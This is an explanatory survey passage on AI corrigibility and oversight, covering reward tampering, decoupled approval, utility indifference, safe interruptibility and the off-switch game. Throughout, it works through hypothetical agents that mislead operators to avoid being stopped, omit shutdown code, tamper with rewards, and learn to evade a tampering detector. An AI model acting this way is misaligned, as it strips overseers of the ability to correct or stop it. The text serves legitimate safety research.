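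Van der Meyden's replacement, TA-security, gives each party a record of the most that party may know. All records start empty. When a party acts, everyone it may influence adds the action to their record, together with the whole of the acting party's record at that moment. Nobody else's record changes. The system is secure if any two runs that give a party the same record also give it the same observations. In the example, the operator's record is the same whichever agent acted first, so the operator's screen must be the same too.

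A stricter variant, TO-security, lets a party pass on only what it has actually observed. Suppose an operator approves a bundle of changes that includes a file the screen never displayed, and the file goes on to affect the switch. TA-security can permit this, because the policy entitled the operator to know what was in the file. TO-security rules it out. Neither definition requires the operator to have read what the screen displayed. TO-security comes closer to meaningful approval, but Eggert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide it in every case, whereas a computer can check TA-security of a finite system in polynomial time.

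None of these definitions specifies what the intermediaries do with the information, a task Rushby calls "a separate problem". Eggert and colleagues explain that designs of this kind assume trusted components simple enough to verify. A monitor that counts deleted files might qualify, but a large language model used as a monitor would not, and neither would an operator. If the property holds for the four-part chain, the agent cannot bypass the operator, but it may still be able to persuade the operator to accept anything that the monitor lets through.

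### Endorsing what the agent says

A programmer can label each piece of data with who may read it and who could have influenced it, instead of drawing arrows between components. A compiler then checks the labels before the program runs. Under strict noninterference, nothing the agent wrote could affect a trusted decision, so practical languages include explicit steps that relax the rule. Endorsement treats information as more trustworthy than its origins would allow, and declassification makes secret information less confidential. If the control software accepts the agent's incident report as grounds for a stop, it endorses the report.

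Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) ask in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* what guarantee can survive once a program contains such steps. Earlier researchers had developed robust declassification, under which an attacker cannot influence what a program reveals or whether it reveals it. A company that wants to keep a pending stop secret needs this property, since otherwise the agent's reports might trigger the disclosure. Cecchetti and colleagues add a matching rule, transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse information only if whoever provided it could have read it.

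The paper's example of a sealed-bid auction helps explain why reading should matter. Alice sends her bid to a trusted auctioneer, who endorses it and broadcasts it in a form that neither bidder can open alone. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can construct a new sealed bid equal to hers plus one. The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's bid, opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer should not have endorsed the bid as Bob's, because it contains a secret that Bob could not see. A password checker can fail similarly if faulty code passes it the stored password as the user's guess, because the user then gets in without knowing the password. Likewise, a correct answer on a hidden spot check is evidence of an AI agent's good work only if the hidden answer could not have entered the agent's submission.

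The formal definition compares four runs. Take two possible secrets and two possible inputs from the attacker, and run the program on every combination. Let tᵢⱼ be the record of the run with secret i and attacker's input j. Leaving aside uninformative choices, such as two secrets that are really the same, transparent endorsement requires that

if t₁₁ and t₁₂ look the same to trusted parties, then so do t₂₁ and t₂₂.

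Changing the secret must not give the attacker any new power over trusted data. Robust declassification swaps the roles of secrets and attacks, so changing the attack must not reveal any more of the secret. If t₁₁ and t₂₁ look the same to the public, then t₁₂ and t₂₂ must as well.

Nonmalleable information flow combines the two conditions while still letting previously endorsed or released data affect later steps. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type checker accepts has this property. They also prove that data that is both secret and untrusted can never influence anything public or trusted, and they implemented the rules in a Haskell library. Showing that a program violates nonmalleable information flow can require comparing four of its runs, while two are enough for noninterference. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) continues this line of research.

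None of this stops the agent from lying. If it writes "all tests passed" when some failed, it can read its own sentence, so the endorsement is transparent and the program is acceptable. Endorsing a password guess is safe because the program then compares the guess with a trusted copy of the password. Endorsing "all tests passed" is safe in the same way only if the operator can compare it with an independent source, such as the test server's own log.

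### When the agent can change its own marks

Retraining is a slower form of correction. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, such as a person's rating, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more. Like the stop command, the reward has to depend on what the agent did, or the agent would learn nothing from it. But the agent's actions can also affect the rating by changing the rater's mind or the equipment that carries the rating.

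Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give this problem a mathematical form. Each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where the function Cₛ describes how state s corrupts the signal. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the sensor that measures its reward short-circuits there. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start.

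Their main negative result is that no agent can do well in general if the possible corruption is unrestricted. Every environment has a mirror image in which the true reward of each state is one minus the original, and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees it. The agent receives the same observations in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The worst-case regret of any strategy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible strategy. The robot has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes as the reward for the shower.

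Limiting the corruption to a few states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which only two states are corrupt and the agent can move about freely, yet it loses almost all the possible reward. When 100 states could be corrupt, the long-run loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. In most such cases this happens even to an agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt and is trying to maximise the true ones, because it can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, and no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward.

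The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if each state's reward is visible either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case the agent can go with the majority, since at most q of the reports can be wrong and all the correct ones agree. For example, suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. If the agent observes from both states that the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, it can be sure that those are the true values. An ordinary agent, which observes each state's reward only from that state, would still have three possibilities after seeing 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

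The vote works only if the corruption depends on the state from which the observation is made. If reports from every state are wrong in the same way, the agent cannot tell this from a world with no corruption. Five reviewers who all rely on a summary the agent wrote are in effect one observer, so their agreement is very little evidence. Everitt and colleagues also think a supervisor's systematic errors of judgement probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

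### Decoupled approval and the REALab experiments

In 2020 a DeepMind group that included three of the same researchers turned the idea into a training method (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently. It carries out one and only asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses only the supervisor's approval of the action the agent asked about.

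Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. It currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, tampering still adds 10, whichever action the agent asked about. Questions about working score 11 half the time and 1 otherwise, averaging 6. Questions about tampering score 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 5. Working therefore averages 1 more than tampering, which is the true difference in approval.

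The general proof for one version of the method takes one line. Let δ be the true approval of the queried action k in state s, let c be the corruption, and let g(k) be the adjustment that makes the agent more likely to choose k. The average update is

E[(δ + c) · g(k)] = E[δ · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)] = E[δ · g(k)].

The corruption separates from g(k) because the agent chose the two actions independently. The agent's probabilities always sum to one, so the adjustments average to zero and the corruption vanishes.

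The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An assistant that puts its user in a good mood may raise every score equally, but one that persuades the user that being persuaded is good for them raises the score for persuasion specifically, and decoupling no longer cancels the effect. The method also assumes that people's approval is accurate, although they may find it harder to judge an action the agent never took.

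To test such methods, the group built REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the feedback is a physical object. Kumar and colleagues store each number as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like anything else in the room. They treat this as a model of tampering in general, including interference with an off-switch. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the intended feedback and the feedback the agent received ever differed by more than 10. Uesato and colleagues trained most agents for about 100 million steps, then measured each over 5,000 episodes:

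| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

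Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard families of learning algorithm. The last row is the baseline, since an agent sometimes knocks a block even when it has nothing to gain. Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to that level, but most of the improvement over ordinary reward came with the change to approval. Approval-trained agents pick whichever action scores best immediately, so they tampered when they passed a block but did not go looking for one. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for tasks where a single high-level action can start a long sequence of steps.

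The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The failed assumption was that a detector accurate on one agent would stay accurate on another that was learning to earn reward despite it. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with training methods that do not reward undetected tampering.

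These older experiments used small game-playing agents, and a neural network stood in for the supervisor. The researchers had trained that network in a version of the task with secure rewards, and nothing the agent did could change the network's judgements. The results therefore show what happens when an agent can corrupt the delivery of a judgement, but they don't test whether it can influence how the supervisor judges.

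### The person in the chain

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the judge does change. A personal assistant learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. Users who depend on addictive games have preferences that are easy to predict and therefore easy to satisfy, so encouraging the dependence raises the ratings. The ratings are still honest and reach the assistant unaltered. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires conversation with the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects. The maintenance agent's task is the harder kind, because the agent writes reports to the person who can stop it.

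Persuasion gives the agent too much influence over the decision, but sometimes the agent has too little. An operator who approves every request makes the same decision whatever the agent does. Noninterference then holds between the agent and the decision, but correction depends on the agent's behaviour no more than random stops would.

An operator's approval rate does not show how carefully they scrutinize requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. An operator who rejects exactly those 10 has an approval rate of 99%, and so does one who rejects 10 at random. The two differ in how much more often they reject harmful requests than harmless ones. The first rejects all of the harmful requests and none of the others, while the second rejects, on average, 1% of each. To measure scrutiny, a company therefore has to know which requests were harmful, and this requires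 a source of information besides the operator's decisions.

Asking permission before acting has an advantage in principle. Uesato and colleagues point out that if a supervisor scores a proposed action before the agent carries it out, the action cannot corrupt its own score. They consider this impractical for training, because a person would have to respond at every step, and offer decoupling as a way to get a similar benefit without the wait. But scoring an action in advance doesn't protect the score from the wording of the proposal, or from earlier actions that changed what the supervisor believes.

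Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, but that oversight can clearly fail easily. Overseers miss inaccurate outputs or intervene badly, and their interventions can introduce new errors and biases. Gaube and colleagues are most concerned about an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. An operator who has a perfectly isolated stop button but only forty seconds to judge each request would be in roughly that position.

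Their framework therefore extends oversight beyond the person at the screen. Real-time overseers correct or halt individual outputs. Systemic overseers look at patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for gradual changes in the tool's performance. This resembles decoupled feedback because people who were not present for a decision assess it, but only to the extent that their evidence is independent. An auditor who compares the diagnosis with the original scan can contradict the tool, but one who sees only the tool's highlighted regions and probability scores may repeat its mistake.

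## Removing the gain: indifference and causal incentives

Useful correction has to depend on what the agent does, so the agent has some influence over the stop command. Designers can try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from this influence by changing its objective so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the operator stops it.

### Which paths can carry an incentive

Everitt and colleagues call their arrow diagrams causal influence diagrams. The arrows never form a loop, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. For the maintenance agent, two routes lead from a decision to utility:

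decision —(isolation cuts here)→ stop command —(indifference cuts here)→ utility

decision → work done → utility

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. Either cut therefore removes the incentive to influence the stop command. Both cuts leave the lower route intact, so the agent still has a reason to work. It should also have a reason to obey the command, which Everitt and colleagues treat separately as a response incentive.

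Their definition of a control incentive compares two quantities. Let U be the agent's utility when it acts optimally. Let U(C_d) be its utility if only the stop command C changed, to what it would have been after some other decision d. The agent has a control incentive over C if, for every optimal way of acting,

E[U(C_d)] ≠ E[U].

Suppose the maintenance agent receives a payoff of 10 for finishing a job and 2 if it is stopped partway through. After an honest report about a risky change, the operator stops the agent half the time. A misleading report takes the agent extra effort, which lowers its payoff by 1, but reduces the chance of a stop to one in ten. An honest report yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average, and a misleading one yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2, so the optimal agent misleads the operator. If the agent made the same effort but the operator responded as though the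 report were honest, the agent would average only 5. Because 5 differs from 8.2, the agent has a control incentive over the stop command.

The theorem is most useful when a path is missing, because that rules out the incentive for all parameter values. When a path exists, the theorem shows only that some parameter values would produce an incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram, which is a problem when the agent's job includes installing new software.

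Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts. If it is rewarded for clicks, it has an incentive to shift users' opinions towards whatever makes their clicks easier to predict. The designers can cut the link between users' opinions and the system's utility by instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Shifting the user's opinions then earns no reward, provided the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions.

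The effect of a stop command is harder to remove from the utility, because a stopped agent gets less done. The best-known proposal is to give the agent extra utility equal to what it loses by being stopped.

### Compensation for a stop

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong wanted to remove the system's reason for doing so without having to understand its other motives.

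Let X be an event with two outcomes, 0 for "carry on" and 1 for "stop". Group together all possible histories that are identical up to X. For each group, let U(E₀) be the average utility if the outcome is 0 and U(E₁) the average if it is 1. Armstrong replaces the original utility u with

v = u if X = 0,

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1.

In the maintenance example, U(E₀) is 10 and U(E₁) is 2, so the compensation is 8. A stopped agent now averages 2 − 2 + 10 = 10, the same as one that finishes. An honest report is therefore worth 10, regardless of how likely it makes a stop. A misleading report is worth 9, because the effort of misleading lowers utility by 1 whether or not the agent is stopped, so the agent no longer has a reason to mislead.

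The compensation has to change with the value the agent expects from continuing. If a larger contract raises the value of finishing to 30, fixed compensation of 8 leaves the agent 20 better off if it avoids the stop. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove that an agent will accept some loss to prevent the button press if a fixed reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause the press if the reward is too high. It could cause the press, perhaps, by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

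They therefore calculate the compensation separately for each action a that the agent might take before the button press:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Here U_N is the utility for normal work and U_S is a utility that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. The agent cannot change f(a) after the press, so it then shuts down, as U_S rewards. Before the press, it will not give up any U_N just to make a press more or less likely.

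In his original version, Armstrong more cautiously recommended a quantum measurement as the triggering event, since its probability stays constant. He also assumed, in part of the argument, that the event is independent of everything before it. An operator's decision depends on earlier events, and a correction channel would be of little use if it didn't.

### No reason to keep the switch working

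Soares and colleagues also prove that their own formula gives the agent no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. They describe an agent that writes control software for construction machinery. If making the machines obey a stop command would reduce the agent's expected utility at all, the agent will leave that function out.

The maintenance agent might face the same choice when it writes a new program for running jobs overnight. Suppose that leaving out the code that halts those jobs on command saves computing time worth 0.01, and that U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown that leaves the jobs running out of control.

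| | Jobs obey the stop command | Jobs ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Value of a press before compensation | 2 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 8 | 1,010.01 |
| Value of a press after compensation | 10 | 10.01 |

The formula fully compensates the agent for the damage, so the saving of 0.01 determines the agent's choice, and would even if the damage were a million times greater.

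The failure is hard to repair because it follows from the designers' goal that, before a press, the agent behave exactly like one that maximises U_N. Such an agent devotes no resources to being easy to stop. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between that design goal and the goal of keeping the switch in working order. Telling the agent to preserve the switch above all else would not resolve the conflict, since the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

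*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related problem with a simpler form of indifference, in which the agent's compensation equals what it would expect to earn once it reaches the point where people can press the button. The agent may still gain by never reaching that point, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. In the paper's example, a slight loss from avoiding the button is enough to make the agent accept shutdown, which is a fragile basis for safety. The next section covers what else an agent needs, drawing on Elliott Thornley's theorems and a stricter property called shutdown instructability.

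### Pressing the button after bad luck

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three goals that such methods may serve. The first is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate it. The second is to change seamlessly from one reward function to another. The third is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if some event could never happen.

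The formula of Soares and colleagues produces effective disbelief, meaning that before the press its agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. They illustrate a strange consequence of this with a coin. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. Suppose it instead builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the runs without a press average 10. The formula makes the runs with a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 from building the arm and builds it.

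The compensation makes runs with a press and runs without one equal on average, but the agent can still influence which runs include a press. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to acting destructively after every disappointing result, so that people press the button for it. It would also gain by changing the habits of an operator who tended to stop it after good results.

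For the maintenance agent, some of this would look like honesty, since it would have a reason to make sure the operator noticed every botched upgrade. But the same objective would reward it for hiding its greatest successes from an operator who found them suspicious.

Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might avoid this problem by asking what its action would cause rather than what would be true in the runs where nobody presses, but nobody has found an easy way to do this. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory page on a website about AI alignment, examines several attempts. One tells the agent to treat a press as having a fixed 25% chance whatever it does. That agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed cutting the button's causes out of the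 agent's calculation. According to the page, such an agent would probably misjudge the real world, where button presses and other events are correlated.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Agents that learn by trial and error raise the same problem in another form, because they can learn to avoid interruptions without being given a plan for doing so. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes now averages 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its owners would rather it went out.

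Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupt it.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of how good it is to take action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant estimate towards a target:

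Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the operator interrupts the agent in s′, where carrying on is worth 10 and the forced stop is worth 2. Q-learning uses the 10, because its update always takes the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the 2, so it gives a lower value to the action that led to the interruption.

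In the example behind Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent can earn 0.9 per step on a route where nobody can interrupt it, or 1 per step on a route where people can. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the routes have long-run values of 1.8 and 2 if nobody interrupts. If people interrupt at least half the time, the interruptible route is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the other one. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the forced one, in its updates.

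If interruptions always succeeded while the agent was still learning, they could prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy. The definition therefore allows some interruptions to fail, as long as the success rate approaches 100% over time. Few operators would want an emergency button with such an allowance. One schedule that satisfies the proof has a failure rate of 1/log t after t steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant lowers that rate, and an agent that already follows the optimal policy doesn't need the allowance.

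The proof also assumes that the signal is delivered. Its probabilities describe what happens after somebody has pressed the button or the agent has received a digitally signed message, and Orseau and Armstrong stress that these probabilities belong to the agent, not its environment. An interruptible agent has not learned a reason to block the signal, but the theorem does not cover the possibility that the agent might block it by accident or that an outsider might block it on purpose. Engineers therefore still have to isolate the command path that carries the signal to the agent.

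A deeper objection, from Arbital, is that Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it cannot represent the possibility of interruption, and a system that understands its own situation is unlikely to have this limitation. Such a system could work out that being stopped would reduce what it achieves, even if no one had ever stopped it. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but they leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible. They mention policy-search methods, the family that includes policy gradient, as an uncertain case.

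Ignoring interruptions is also sometimes the wrong behaviour. If a company shuts its agent down at 2 a.m. every day, the agent should finish or save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Leaving a path out of the objective

Indifference leaves the path from command to utility in place and tries to balance what flows along it. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the agent's objective as if the path were not there. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs or the machinery that delivers a reward. The agent's score for an action a is then

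the utility of a, with the delicate part Z set to the value it would have had after a default action.

Because the value of Z in this calculation does not depend on a, the agent cannot raise its score by changing Z.

In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and gets 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, so its reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short route then gives no reward, so the agent takes the long one.

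If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It would be less desirable around an off-switch, because such an agent would have no reason to break the switch but might take advantage of one that had already broken.

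The method requires a good deal of knowledge:

- **The causal graph.** Designers have to decide what the variables are and which affect which. The calculation removes only the paths in the graph, so a forgotten shared disk between the agent and the control software would remain a usable route.
- **The delicate part.** They have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical judgement, and be able to observe it at least in part. Observing a reward file is easy compared with observing an operator's beliefs.
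- **The default.** They have to estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's chosen action. They can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule of thumb for how it normally changes, or freeze it at its present value.

The last item is especially hard because no experiment can measure the required quantity for effects that last more than one step. That quantity depends on what one part of the world would have done under one action while everything else responded to a different action, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The decoupled approval method from the previous section is a special case that uses a second sample from the agent's own policy as its default.

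Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 100 repetitions, three versions of the objective all slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy. None of them stopped it, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Good recommendations therefore still changed users' preferences after the incentive to change them was gone, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

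### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines the two approaches. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to leave, every remaining reward in the episode is 0, and the episode ends before the door opens.

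While the door is shut, the agent cannot affect the outside world. Once the door opens, the agent can affect the world through what the operator has read, but the rewards it was trying to maximise are already fixed. The agent's actions therefore cannot affect the current episode's reward through the outside world, so it would gain nothing by seizing power there.

That argument describes the true situation, but the agent acts on what it has learned about the world. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, and that it could get somebody to change that number later by tricking the operator. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, in general, a causal diagram that looks safe does not guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

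Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

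The paper does not say when "eventually" is, and it offers only informal arguments for the period before then. The evidence for the memory assumption is also slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten game-playing and control programs and found that those for larger environments tended to use more memory. They present this as a sign that people can test the assumption, not as a settled result. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the main conclusion and calls the design impractical.

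The theorem concerns the agent's goals outside the room and does not make the agent indifferent to being stopped. If the agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step and the operator leaves after step 40 of a 100-step episode, the agent loses the 48 it would have earned over the remaining steps. It therefore has a reason to keep the operator in the room, by persuasion or otherwise. Cohen and colleagues limit the length of each episode and consider threats to the operator unlikely to be credible, because the operator could defeat a threat by leaving and then doing nothing.

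The proof depends on strong physical isolation. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the design requires a formally verified operating system with no outside connection. It also assumes that no information leaves the room before the episode ends, not even through the operator. To show that such isolation might be achievable, Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes. A metal cage blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, out of the operator's reach, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside.

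Even this design rests on assumptions about physics, for example that information can travel only through sound and other waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. The room also needs at least one solid support, which can transmit vibrations. Cohen and colleagues propose damping the vibrations and masking the rest with random noise, but they leave the engineering unsolved. They argue that this could keep the leak below a chosen number of bits per episode. The causal diagram in their proof, however, has no arrow for this leak, so the proof assumes there is none.

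## What has been proved about agents that leave the switch alone

Compensation makes an agent indifferent to being stopped. An agent could also have its own reason to let people decide whether to stop it, because it may learn what they want from their decision. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea as the off-switch game in 2017, and many later results extend or respond to it.

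### The off-switch game

An agent is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the human either allow the action or switch the agent off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human, who knows U. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

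E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

When the agent thinks the action might help but might also do harm, waiting is strictly better than the best it can do alone.

Suppose the maintenance agent is 90% sure that a database upgrade is safe. A safe upgrade is worth 10, and an unsafe one is worth −20 because it destroys data. The last row of the table models the fallible operator's rationality as a single probability, following *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025).

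| Agent's choice | Upgrade is safe (90%) | Upgrade is unsafe (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an operator who is always right | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for an operator who is wrong one time in five | 8 | −4 | 6.8 |

The agent waits for the perfect operator but bypasses the fallible one. If the operator errs with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the agent waits only when e is below 2/11, or about 18%.

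The incentive also weakens if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. If it can rehearse the upgrade on a copy of the database and learn for certain whether it is safe, it can get the full 9 without the operator. Any delay or mistake by the operator can then only reduce that payoff. The incentive weakens, too, as the agent becomes more confident that the upgrade is safe. When the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1%, the benefit of waiting for a perfect operator falls from 2 to 0.2.

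*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the agent never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but leaves it alone with a less rational human only if it is uncertain. In the example, an agent that is sure either way does better by not waiting for the fallible operator. If it is sure the upgrade is safe, it gets 10 by acting and 8 by waiting. If it is sure the upgrade is unsafe, it gets 0 by turning itself off and −4 by waiting.

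The agent's uncertainty also has to rest on accurate prior beliefs. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an agent with inaccurate priors may ignore instructions. An agent that has ruled out data loss from the start will treat a stop command meant to prevent it as the operator's mistake, even though the agent's own belief is the error the operator needs to correct.

The correction channel in the game works by assumption. A decision to switch off always stops the agent, and the agent cannot edit what the human sees. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps and includes the original as a special case. In the many-step version, the agent defers because of the rewards it has learned, whether or not it is uncertain, so its deference is only as reliable as those rewards.

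### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt allow the agent to influence the human. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does. Their general setting is a chain:

agent's first decision → human's request (H) → agent's second decision → shutdown (S) → human's utility (U)

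H = 0 means that the human requests a stop, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents it has created have stopped. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever somebody sets the request to "stop", for whatever reason, the agent stops.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests a stop whenever, given what the human can see, stopping has higher expected utility than continuing.
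- **Caution:** E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Stopping the agent does no harm on average, compared with a neutral level of zero.

Any shutdown instructable agent provably has E[U] ≥ 0. When stopping would be better, the vigilant human asks for a stop and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour is at least as good as stopping. The agent's expected utility is therefore at least that of an agent that always stops, which is at least zero by the caution condition.

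Vigilance formalizes the requirement that the agent not inappropriately influence the human. An agent that hides evidence or threatens the user into leaving it on fails this condition. Caution is also needed, because an agent could make itself so disruptive to stop, perhaps by taking over the company's payroll, that even a vigilant operator would leave it running.

The conditions still permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it, because the net effect is good. An agent may even manipulate the human into being more vigilant. Because the definition concerns the effects of the agent's behaviour, it is easier to test than one about intentions. However, it applies only to a particular agent with a particular human.

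Their second main result shows why control matters even when the agent knows what people want. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user, works out the user's real wishes anyway, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user says. It stops exactly when it should, but the user has no control over it. A non-obstructive agent leaves the human at least as well off as an immediate stop would, even if the human's values and behaviour change. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The manipulative chatbot fails the non-obstruction requirement when the user simply wants to be obeyed.

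These conditions are hard to build into an agent because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for correction. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. But their guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect some existing methods not to meet this requirement.

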